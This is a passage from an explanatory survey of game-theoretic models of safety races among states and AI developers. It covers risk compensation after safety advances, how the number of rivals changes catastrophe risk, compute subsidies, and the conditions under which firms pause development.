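At this point the leader stops deploying partially and waits, even though partial deployment is as safe as it was before. Waiting gives the laggard time to catch up, but the leader now expects a tie to lead to partial deployment instead of full deployment, so it has less to fear from a tie.

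At e = 0.6, the two thresholds are about 31 and 34 percent. The risk peaks at 33 percent, compared with 18 percent at e = 0.3, and the peak occurs at a higher δ₀. The leader still deploys partially beyond the second threshold, so the risk never falls as low as it does in the milder race.

### How hostility changes the value of safety research

Suppose research lowers δ₀ from 25 to 20 percent. At e = 0.6, the states were already deploying fully, so the overall risk falls from 27 to 21 percent. At e = 0.3, the same research raises the overall risk from 4 to 10 percent, and lowering δ₀ further to 15 percent raises it to 16 percent. Even making full deployment as safe as partial deployment leaves the risk slightly above the original 4 percent.

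Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce risk when hostility is high, and that a milder race needs larger safety improvements before risk falls. Players in a milder race show more restraint, so they can give up more of it as the technology becomes safer. The milder race is still at least as safe at every value of δ₀, so the finding is not an argument for hostility.

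The conclusion also depends on how dangerous the technology is to begin with. If research lowers δ₀ from 40 to 30 percent, the risk doesn't change at e = 0.3, but at e = 0.6 it rises from 8 to 32 percent, because at 40 percent even the more hostile states had been holding back their most powerful version. At e = 0.1, the states can wait for mastery at every value of δ₀ in the table, and the risk is always zero. Someone deciding whether to publish a safety improvement would therefore want to know whether the players are already using the version it makes safer, which their hostility only partly indicates.

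Risk compensation can occur without a rival. Trammell considers a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, given the amount of safety work that others have done, S. The system avoids catastrophe with probability exp(−C/S). The laboratory gets C + k if the system avoids catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, where k is the value of life without the technology. The laboratory's best choice is C = S − k, or to deploy nothing if S is less than k.

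With k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 leads the laboratory to raise C from 1 to 3, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 39 to 53 percent. With k = 0, the risk is 63 percent however much safety work anyone does. The value k resembles 1 − e in a race, where 1 − e is what a player keeps if a rival wins without a catastrophe. A player with more to protect takes less risk, but has more room to increase that risk when safety improves.

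The result changes if there is a limit to how much capability is worth having. If C cannot exceed 1 in the first example, doubling S reduces the risk from 39 to 22 percent. Trammell suggests that safety improvements have made flying safer because passengers would gain little from a more reckless flight. Racing drivers, however, can win by going slightly faster, and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong in NASCAR. Stafford and colleagues' hostile states are more like airlines than racing drivers, because once they always deploy the most powerful version they have, they cannot respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk.

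### When cheaper safety pays for speed

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, competitors do not choose between a few versions of a technology. They buy computing power, or compute, and divide it between performance and safety. Each competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are

A × (safety compute)^α / (performance)^θ,

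where performance is B × (performance compute)^β. A is the productivity of safety research, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more powerful system safe. In the main version of the model, each competitor can cause a disaster whether or not it wins.

Jensen and colleagues find that if identical competitors all get cheaper compute, the race becomes more dangerous when θ is greater than α/β. A competitor that doubles both its safety and its performance compute multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but can raise or lower the risk of doom depending on the size of the market.

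Cheaper compute helps with both safety and performance. An advance in safety research alone would raise A. The effect on identical competitors follows from Jensen and colleagues' formulas, though they do not work through this case. In the next table, A doubles from 10 to 20 for two firms, with α = β = 0.5 and θ = B = 1. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −d, so e = 1/(1 + d).

| Hostility | Risk before | Risk after, if spending stayed the same | Risk after firms adjust | Share of compute spent on safety |
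|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 94% → 83% |
| e = 0.5 | 16.7% | 8.9% | 11.9% | 52% → 37% |
| e = 0.9 | 24.1% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 31% → 21% |

The firms respond by moving compute from safety to performance. Since both do it, neither improves its chance of winning. This response cancels about three quarters of the potential reduction in risk at e = 0.1, compared with about a third at e = 0.9. The effect of hostility is therefore in the same direction as in Stafford and colleagues' comparison at δ₀ = 25 percent, but here the advance in safety research still makes every race somewhat safer.

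### Subsidising one competitor

Jensen and colleagues also ask what happens if only one competitor gets cheaper compute. A large enough subsidy can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised player can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. The result for large subsidies assumes that players value performance only as a means of winning. A player that wanted a more powerful system for its own sake might spend the subsidy on performance instead of safety.

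If one player is better at turning compute into performance, the effect of a moderate subsidy depends on θ, which measures how much harder it is to make more powerful systems safe. When θ is high, subsidizing the stronger player is better than subsidizing the weaker one, because a bigger lead puts less pressure on the stronger player to cut corners. In one example, though, giving no subsidy is better still once θ is high enough. When θ is low and each player can cause a disaster separately, subsidizing the weaker player is better, because a wider gap would push that player to neglect safety.

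Subsidising the player who cares more about safety reduces risk if the players disagree strongly about how difficult safety is and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if one player simply minds a disaster more, and so has a lower e, it is often safer to subsidise its rival. The more hostile player is then under a little less pressure to cut safety, and the more careful one will not cut much safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them.

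### Making the less dangerous choice safer

A safety advance is less likely to backfire if it makes restraint more attractive. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by improving a weaker version of a technology, so that states use it instead of a more powerful one. They also suggest waiting to share some results until the improvement is large. In their example, the major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and modest progress on safety might persuade them that the remaining risk was acceptable.

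Making the weaker version safer can also raise the overall risk. Suppose that e is 0.15 in Stafford and colleagues' example and δ₀ is 25 percent, so that two tied states wait for mastery and the risk is zero. If research lowers the risk of partial deployment from 5 to 3 percent, the states will start to deploy partially, and the overall risk will rise to about 5 percent.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh distinguish two kinds of progress. Lowering the hazard that firms face when their capability is above the safety threshold favours racing, while making the threshold rise faster favours keeping pace with it. Suppose that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, that the profit coefficients are a = 2 and b = 1, and that the threshold rises at half the firms' maximum speed. Two firms that both start at the threshold can then keep pace with it forever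 only if the hazard is at least 0.5 per unit of time. If an invention lowers the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4, they can no longer sustain this restraint, and firms that race forever will eventually suffer a disaster. If the threshold instead rises at 70 percent of maximum speed, a hazard of 0.3 is enough to sustain restraint.

Safety work cannot speed up development if something else fixes the pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single regulated laboratory that moves compute from serving customers to safety research without changing when it reaches each level of capability. In one scenario, the extra research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. These figures depend on assumed levels of danger, but they show how much safety research could achieve if nobody used the gains to move faster.

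### How common is the reversal?

Even in Stafford and colleagues' model, a safety improvement raises the risk only if it lowers δ₀ past a threshold but not far enough beyond it. At e = 0.3, any improvement that starts from a δ₀ below 17 percent reduces the risk, and one that leaves δ₀ above 21 percent doesn't change it.

The reversal also depends on assuming that states reach the equilibrium with the least risk. With e = 0.3 and δ₀ = 25 percent, tied states can limit themselves to partial deployment, but full deployment by both is also an equilibrium, with a risk of 26 percent. If both were already deploying fully, lowering δ₀ to 20 percent would reduce the risk to 21 percent. A reader of Trammell's post made a similar objection about AI, arguing that developers may never hold back much for safety, in which case they have little restraint to abandon. Trammell agreed that developers were not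 showing much restraint at the time but thought this had a good chance of changing.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others, in which competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. A footnote describes an increase in risk as an edge case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice", because it requires a breakthrough that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. But Stafford and colleagues find that risk increases over a wide range of values. The small number of versions in their model probably makes the jumps larger, but the laboratory in Trammell's model can choose any level of capability and still takes more risk.

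Evidence from outside the models suggests that people usually offset only part of a safety gain by taking more risks. Many studies after Peltzman's found little or no risk compensation, though Trammell points out that drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, which varied the danger directly, participants chose unsafe development less often when the private risk was highest, as risk compensation would predict. But the estimated effect was about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

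## Do more rivals make the race riskier?

In Armstrong and colleagues' static model, adding teams usually raised the risk of disaster. Polborn finds the opposite for players who value the prize less than they fear the disaster. The race is most dangerous with two such players, and each additional player makes it safer. Yet in a paper he co-wrote a year later with Bueno de Mesquita and others, dividing an industry among more firms makes the race riskier. Polborn's model and the joint model differ in who can cause the disaster and in what stays constant as rivals join.

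### The loosest player sets the risk

Each of the N players in Polborn's model chooses x, which is how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. For example, x could be the explosive yield of a bomb or the range of things an AI system may do on its own. If any player's x exceeds an unknown threshold, the technology causes a disaster for everyone, so the chance of disaster depends only on the largest x chosen.

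If there is no disaster, each player's chance of winning is proportional to x^α (the Tullock contest function), where α is the decisiveness of the race. The payoffs are again p for winning, 0 for losing and −1 for disaster, so e = p/(1 + p).

A player that is stricter than the loosest one can relax its restrictions to the loosest player's level without adding danger, and each step toward that level improves its chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same x in any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, even if some care much less about the prize than others.

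The player with the largest p has the most to gain from going beyond the common level. If that player has no incentive to do so, neither does anyone else, so the other players' values of p don't affect which levels can be equilibria.

Suppose that the risk rises in proportion to x and that α = 3. Two players with p = 0.1 (e = 0.09) can hold the risk to 6.7 percent. If one of them has p = 1 (e = 0.5) instead, the lowest risk they can sustain is 33 percent. The cautious player's expected payoff falls from −0.02 to −0.30, and it can't do better by being stricter, because that would reduce its chance of winning without lowering the risk. Both payoffs are below 0, so in either case the cautious player would have been better off if its rival had won safely.

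Polborn also applies the model to criminal gangs fighting over a city, where too much violence may provoke a government crackdown on all of them. A gang that restrains itself while another provokes the government loses territory and still suffers the crackdown.

The result depends on players being able to drop restrictions for free. If a higher x required expensive investment, Polborn expects that players who value winning much less might choose a lower x than the most eager players do.

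It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be totally reckless, because a single player that tightened its restrictions would lose ground without reducing the risk. The 6.7 and 33 percent figures are for the safest equilibrium. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in games of this kind would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, and notes that only that equilibrium remains if the players move one after another.

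### When are two rivals worse than three?

At a common level x, the most eager player will not want to go slightly further if

α × (N − 1)p / (N(N + p)) ≤ ε(x).

Here ε is the survival elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of avoiding disaster falls when x rises by 1 percent. If loosening restrictions by 1 percent lowers that chance from 60 to 58.8 percent, ε is 2. The fraction multiplied by α measures the pull toward recklessness.

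Extra rivals weaken the incentive to loosen restrictions because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest. With α = 3, a player that loosens its restrictions by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points against one equal rival, but by only 0.27 points against nine. A player with more rivals is also less likely to win, so it expects to lose less of the prize in a disaster, which makes it more reckless. But a disaster also threatens the player's own survival, and Polborn points out that dying is just as bad for it however many other players die.

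Polborn proves that the pull weakens with every player after the second if p is below 1. His formula also shows what happens with larger prizes, a case he does not work out. The pull is p/(2(2 + p)) for two players and 2p/(3(3 + p)) for three. The first is larger only if 3(3 + p) > 4(2 + p), which simplifies to p < 1. If N could take any value, the pull would be strongest at

N = 1 + √(1 + p) = 1 + 1/√(1 − e).

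The pull is strongest with two players if e is below 0.5, with three if e is between 0.5 and 0.83, and with four if e is between 0.83 and 0.92. At e = 1, the pull with N players is (N − 1)/N, so every extra rival strengthens it.

The next table gives the lowest risk that identical players can sustain when α = 3 and risk rises in proportion to x, as long as total recklessness would carry a higher risk than the one shown.

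| Hostility | 2 players | 3 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.09 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| e = 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 29% | 21% |
| e = 0.9 | 55% | 60% | 61% | 56% |

Hostility matters more than the number of players for every player count in the table, and decisiveness (α) can matter more too. If total recklessness carries a 50 percent risk, two players with p = 0.1 become totally reckless once α passes 42. At that level, a player with a 10 percent lead wins 98 percent of the time.

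The condition on the pull is necessary for an equilibrium but not sufficient. It ensures that no player gains by going slightly beyond the common level, but a player might still gain by going much further. This matters most when there are many players, because each has a small chance of winning unless it goes far beyond the others.

With ten players, p = 0.1 and α = 30, Polborn treats the condition as an equality, which gives a risk of 21 percent. At that level, a player that loosened its restrictions by 10 percent would raise its chance of winning (if no disaster happened) from 10 to 66 percent, while the risk of disaster would rise only to 23 percent. It would take that gamble, so 21 percent cannot be an equilibrium. The lowest risk at which no player wants to break away is about 34 percent, compared with 42 percent for two players. Extra rivals still make this race safer, but by much less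 than the formula implies. (The figures in the table allow for large deviations as well as small ones.)

All of this assumes the newcomers are no more eager than the players already racing. If a third player that values the prize only 12 percent more than the others joins two players with p = 0.1, the race becomes slightly riskier. Real competitors differ in how much they want to win, and the most eager of ten is likely to be more eager than the most eager of two. A crowded race could therefore be more dangerous than a smaller one even if hostility is low.

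### If only the winner can cause the disaster

Polborn's result reverses if only the winner's x counts, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Keeping his contest and payoffs and making this one change, the pull for identical players becomes

e(N − 1)/N,

which rises with N at every level of hostility. With e = 0.09 and α = 3, the risk is then 12 percent with two players and 20 percent with ten, instead of 6.7 and 3.4 percent.

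This is because a player's recklessness now endangers it only when it wins. With ten equal players, each wins a tenth of the time, so most of the danger a player faces comes from the other players' choices. Adding rivals still reduces what a player gains by loosening its restrictions, but it reduces the harm the player can expect from doing so even more.

The number of players can also matter because dangers add up. Polborn assumes a single unknown threshold that is the same for everyone, so ten players at the same x are no more dangerous than one. That assumption suits the fear about igniting the atmosphere, where the physics would be the same for any country's bomb, but not laboratories that each handle a dangerous virus. Ten laboratories that each run a 3 percent risk of a leak are individually more careful than two that each run a 7 percent risk, but the chance of at least one leak is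 26 percent among the ten and 14 percent among the two.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Polborn's model, safety uses no resources, but it makes players weaker competitors. In the later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms split limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

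Suppose a single firm with 100 units of resources would spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety. If five firms with 20 units each spend 14 on speed and 6 on safety, total spending on speed rises to 70. Unless the firms share what they learn, the winner's system has only 6 units of safety work behind it. Even if each firm had split its resources in the same proportions as the single firm, the winner would have had only 12 units of safety work.

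This differs from adding a player to Polborn's model. A start-up divides the pool if its founders come from an existing laboratory and its money would otherwise have gone to that laboratory. A start-up that attracts new investors, or a country that starts its own programme, also makes the pool bigger. The fragmentation result covers only the first case, and the effect of a bigger pool depends on the number of firms.

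### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the authors, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) why firms above the critical number still race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it is in the market, she said, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

For example, suppose that winning is worth 1, losing 0 and disaster −9, and that AGI carries a 20 percent risk of disaster whoever builds it. Building AGI is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if four other firms are certain to go ahead, a firm that stays out can expect −1.8. If it joins them and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect −1.64. All five firms therefore race, although each would get 0 if none did.

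The expected loss of 1.8 from disaster is the same whether the firm joins or not, so it does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the same for when firms deploy. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that sets the timing, and making it worse does not deter anyone.

This cancellation occurs only if a firm's own choice doesn't change the risk. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the others raises the risk, so the prospect of a worse disaster makes it more careful. A firm may have no reason to leave a race that will go ahead without it, but still have a reason not to be the most reckless firm in it.

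Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but it makes doom less likely below the critical number and more likely above it. A likely reason is that when success is worth having, a firm wants to protect it and puts enough of the extra resources into safety to outweigh the faster pace. When success has a negative expected value, a firm races mainly because its rivals would get there anyway, and richer rivals give it more reason to hurry.

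Limiting firms' computing power could therefore backfire when there are only a few firms. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that it might be better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Mergers would reduce the number of competitors but also change who controls the technology, so whether they are a good way to do this is a separate question.

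An extra competitor can make the race safer if it is cautious enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can sometimes improve the outcome. According to UChicago Harris, private firms become more careful in response to such a project or to a rival that credibly commits to slowing down. In Polborn's model, by contrast, an entrant with little interest in the prize would end up as reckless as everyone else, because restraint would only weaken it.

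### Letting a rival go first

A firm may also delay deployment to learn from a rival's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that two competing firms can deploy earlier or later than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit.

Their model has two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that deploys in the first period finds out whether its technology is safe and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits can run a private test, which detects an unsafe technology with probability β, and can also see how its rival's deployment went. The more similar the two technologies are, the more the waiting firm learns about its own from its rival's deployment.

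A firm alone in the market earns a profit of 1 in each period if its technology is safe and pays L in liability if it is unsafe. Firms that share the market split profits and liability equally, except that a firm that deployed first keeps a share k, greater than half, if its rival joins later.

The table gives expected profits for two cases, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas with L = 1 and equal weight on the two periods. In each case, the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe.

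| | λ = 0.55, perfect test, k = 0.8 | λ = 0.6, test detects 75%, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.225 each | 0.069 each |
| One deploys early | 0.26 for the early firm, 0.09 for the other | 0.04 for the early firm, 0.16 for the other |
| Both deploy early | 0.175 each | 0.10 each |

In the first case, testing would reveal everything that early deployment could, so the firms should wait. But each does better by deploying early whatever the other does, so they end up with 0.175 instead of 0.225. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier two-firm example.

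The second case is a prisoner's dilemma about waiting. The test misses a quarter of unsafe technologies, so early deployment provides useful information. But each firm would prefer its rival to take the risk of deploying first, which secures only a slightly larger share of the market. Both therefore wait and get a payoff of 0.069, although they would get 0.10 if both deployed.

The first problem is worse when the technologies are similar. A first-mover advantage matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe, since otherwise at least one firm leaves the market. If the technologies in the first case were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 45 to 20 percent. A firm would then deploy early only if it expected its rival to do so, because deploying together halves each firm's expected loss in the first period. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear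 of missing out. They point out that many AI systems are built on the same few models, so an industry with many products may still have highly correlated risks.

As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms shift from deploying too early to waiting too long. With L = 1 and equally weighted periods, neither firm deploys early once λ exceeds about 0.73, whether or not they compete.

"Too late" here means later than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, the public is best off when nobody deploys early. In that case, a firm that waits for its rival to go first is acting in the public's interest, even if it waits to avoid the cost of an experiment.

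To learn from a rival's disaster, a firm must also survive it. In this model, a disaster harms society and the responsible firm pays its liability, but the other firm's profits do not directly fall. The other firm may even gain, because it can have the whole market if its own technology is safe. With a small first-mover advantage and independent risks, the prospect of this gain can make both firms wait. This reasoning does not apply to a disaster that destroys every competitor.

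### How to choose between the models

The models disagree about the number of rivals largely because they describe different kinds of race.

| | Who can cause the disaster | What stays fixed | Who gets the prize | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner | The range of capabilities | The highest score takes it all | Usually riskier |
| Polborn | The loosest player, for everyone | The prize and the unknown threshold | Stronger players have better chances or larger shares | Safer after two players if e is below 0.5 |
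| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A firm that achieves AGI | The industry's total resources | The first firm to achieve AGI | Riskier |
| Choi and colleagues | Any firm with an unsafe technology | Two firms, competing or coordinating | Shared, with more for an early firm | Deployment too early or too late |

How the prize is divided determines how quickly the incentive to cut corners weakens as the number of rivals grows. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or nine. In Polborn's contest, loosening safety by the same percentage has about a third as much effect against nine rivals as against one.

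Whether a competitor that is going to lose can still cause the disaster is probably the most useful thing to find out about a real technology. If it can, and the players fear disaster much more than defeat, each has a strong reason to be careful however many rivals there are, although the separate risks may still add up. If only the winner's technology is dangerous, adding rivals weakens that reason, because players who are unlikely to win have little to lose by being reckless.

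## When will rivals slow down or stop without being forced to?

When firms can watch each other, one can stop and see whether the other follows, which is impossible in a one-shot race. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh quote them at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and ask why firms that feel this way might still keep going. In their model, firms care only about profit, nobody can force them to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The more advanced firm's technology level determines the hazard rate of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits.

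### How far do firms go?

Once its rival has stopped, a firm should keep developing as long as the percentage growth rate of its profit is higher than the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. If another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues, but it would stop if the chance were 4 percent. The size of its profits makes no difference, because continuing puts all of its future profits at risk and raises them by a percentage, so a larger firm has more to gain and more to lose in the same proportion.

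How fast a firm's profit grows can depend on how advanced its rival is. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows with its own technology. Suppose the prize grows at a rate of 0.3 per unit of progress, and the market share gained by pulling ahead of an equal rival adds another 0.5 to the growth rate of profit. The hazard rate at level x is 0.2 × exp(0.4x).

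If the firms are equally advanced, the total of 0.8 exceeds the hazard rate until they reach level 3.47. If the rival were stuck at the start, a firm would soon have most of the market and little share left to gain, so it would stop at level 1.91. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always ends up between these two levels, provided that each firm sees immediately when the other stops and both know that both are rational.

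In a revised version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh describe the upper limit as the stopping point of a firm that mistakenly expects its rival to stand still. Such a firm expects to gain market share by pulling ahead, but its rival is advancing at the same speed, so neither gains any.

| Where the firms stop | Level | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| The best point for both, if they could commit to stopping together | 1.01 | 22% |
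| Lower limit | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.47 | 78% |

If the firms could commit to stopping together, each would keep half the market, and they would weigh the hazard only against the growth of the prize. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh plot for this case, both firms instead go to the upper limit. Most of the risk therefore comes from competition for market share in which neither firm gains any.

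If the contest is much more decisive, one firm may stop early and accept a smaller share. Its rival then faces a weaker competitor and has less to gain from continuing, so it stops before the upper limit and the danger ends sooner.

### Why a visible stop brings another

Both firms stop at the upper limit. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and want to stop too, and can therefore count on the rival to stop at once. If it continued, the best it could hope for is that its rival would stay where it was, and even then continuing would not be worth the extra risk.

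This reasoning doesn't help the firms stop any earlier. Below the limit, if one firm stops, the other still gains by continuing and would take some of the first firm's market share. In the example, seeing each other clearly prevents an endless race but still leaves a 78 percent chance of disaster.

Beyond the limit, the firms are in something like an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if the other will. How quickly they learn of each other's decisions then matters.

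### When the rival notices late

To study delay, Fudenberg and Koh use the profit formula with the coefficients a and b, where a is a firm's gain from its own progress and b is the harm from its rival's. They assume a constant hazard λ larger than a, so each firm would stop immediately if it knew its rival had stopped. In their illustration, a = 0.5, b = 0.25, λ = 1 and firms discount future profits at rate r = 0.1. The value of each course of action, as a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit, is as follows.

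| | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(r + λ − a + b) | 1.18 |
| One stops and its rival never does | 1/(r + λ + b) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first is worse off until its rival notices. Its own technology stands still, its rival's progress eats into its profits, and the danger continues. If the delay is random, stopping first is better than an endless race when the rate at which the rival would notice is above

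ra/(λ − a + b),

which is 1/15 here. An average delay of up to 15 units of time is therefore tolerable, although a race would reach disaster after one unit on average. With a delay that long, the rival has only a one-in-sixteen chance of noticing before the disaster. The firm should still stop, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

If detection is slower than this, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. If detection is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But the second to stop gets a slightly better technology at its rival's expense, so the firms enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

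Fast detection keeps this war short because the advantage of stopping second lasts only as long as the detection delay, while every moment of holding out exposes both firms to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once detection is fast enough, firms' expected overrun of the upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

### A rival that may never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would respond at all. When the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, there are three zones. The table uses the same numbers as before and an average delay of two units.

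| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Never stop, so disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either both stop at once or neither ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Cannot be certain to race forever, and become more likely to stop as trust rises |

The two thresholds correspond to two ways of stopping. Suppose first that both firms expect rational firms to stop on a known date. If its rival is crazy, a firm that stops on that date gets 0.44 less than it would by racing on. If its rival is rational, the firm gets 10 by stopping, but only 5.45 by racing on until it confirms that the rival has stopped. It therefore stops if the odds that its rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, a probability of 8.7 percent.

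Stopping first is harder to justify when the rival will respond only to news. The firm again loses 0.44 if the rival is crazy, but it gains only 2.07 compared with an endless race if the rival is rational. So the odds that the rival is rational must be above 0.44/2.07, which gives the second threshold.

In the top zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds to the actual odds. This upper limit is almost 100 percent just above the threshold, but falls to 4.4 percent if each firm gives its rival an even chance of being rational.

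Low thresholds do not imply a low risk of disaster, because they describe only what rational firms do. A crazy firm races until disaster strikes, whatever its rival does. If each firm has a 17.4 percent chance of being rational, both are rational only 3 percent of the time, so the risk of disaster is at least 97 percent. Even if each is 90 percent likely to be rational, the risk is at least 19 percent.

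### How faster detection can hurt before it helps

Faster news that a firm has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring the agreed date and waiting for confirmation. The next table shows both effects for a firm that believes there is an 8 percent chance its rival is rational. An endless race is worth 1.18 in every case.

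| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | Both can stop on an agreed date, or neither ever does |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Neither ever stops |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | An endless race is no longer certain |

With a delay of 4, waiting for confirmation isn't worthwhile, so a firm that expects a rational rival to stop on the agreed date stops too. With a delay of 1, the firm would rather wait. A rational rival would too, and stopping first is worth less to either firm than an endless race, so neither stops and the confirmation never comes. With a delay of 0.25, stopping first is worth more than an endless race.

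The bad range covers delays between about 0.56 and 2.3. An inspection system that cut the delay from 4 to 1 would therefore eliminate the only safe outcome between two rational firms, even though it gave both better information. The bad range can disappear when firms trust each other more. If each firm thinks its rival has a 50 percent chance of being rational, all three delays in the table are in the top zone.

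### If stopping does not end the danger

All of these results assume that the danger comes from advancing and disappears when both firms stop. If a technology stays as dangerous as it was when development stopped, a firm can only avoid a further increase in the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that the upper limit then comes where the proportional growth in profit falls to

(growth of the hazard rate) / (r + hazard rate).

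A severe but constant hazard would not make any firm stop, since firms would face it whether they stopped or not. A uniformly higher hazard can even prolong the race through a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which firms that may not survive for long have less future profit to protect.

A pause is more useful if safety research can catch up in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh model this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and also let firms resume after a pause. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at any time, while the safety threshold, above which danger begins, rises at a fixed speed g below 1.

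### Racing, pacing or both

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. Racing firms always develop at full speed. Pacing firms that are level with each other and on the threshold advance with it at speed g, so they face no danger. If one firm is behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits, by pausing or by keeping to the threshold, as long as waiting is worthwhile.

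The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold exactly as bad as the actual one. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it. The figures in the middle column are for a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and no lasting pacing |
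| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a joint race with joint pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate a − b. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at only g(a − b), but without risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to growth. If the effective hazard is lower than this, a firm will abandon any pacing arrangement. The worst its rival can do is race as well, so a firm that races can always earn at least as much as it would in a joint race.

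To find the upper cutoff, suppose the rival always races. A leader on the threshold that slows to speed g gives up (1 − g)a of growth in its own profit but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above (1 − g)a, the leader prefers to slow down for a while even though the rival won't, so racing everywhere cannot be an equilibrium.

In the middle region, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of the laggard. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down until the laggard catches up is worth about 0.370 if both then keep pace, but only 0.340 if the laggard keeps racing. A leader that refuses to slow down in this situation may do so only because it expects the laggard to keep racing.

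Firms must also start to cooperate early. Suppose that the hazard is 0.8 everywhere above the threshold and firms discount at a rate of 3. Two equally advanced firms that are slightly above the threshold will pause until it rises to meet them. If they are more than about 0.05 above it, they will race forever, because they would lose too much growth and be exposed to danger while they waited. At full speed, a firm moves that far above the threshold in a tenth of a unit of time.

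Threats cannot sustain pacing in the low-hazard region. A grim trigger that punishes deviation with an endless race works only where each firm already prefers joint pacing to a joint race. If the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium that starts on the threshold is an endless race.

Firms that manage to cooperate may still choose to accept some danger. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which patient firms take turns developing at full speed, and both earn more than they would by pacing.

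### Capabilities hidden until deployment

So far, the firms in the model see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a laboratory may use its best systems internally for months before outsiders know about them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it. Until deployment, the system is invisible to the rival, earns no profits and does not add to the danger.

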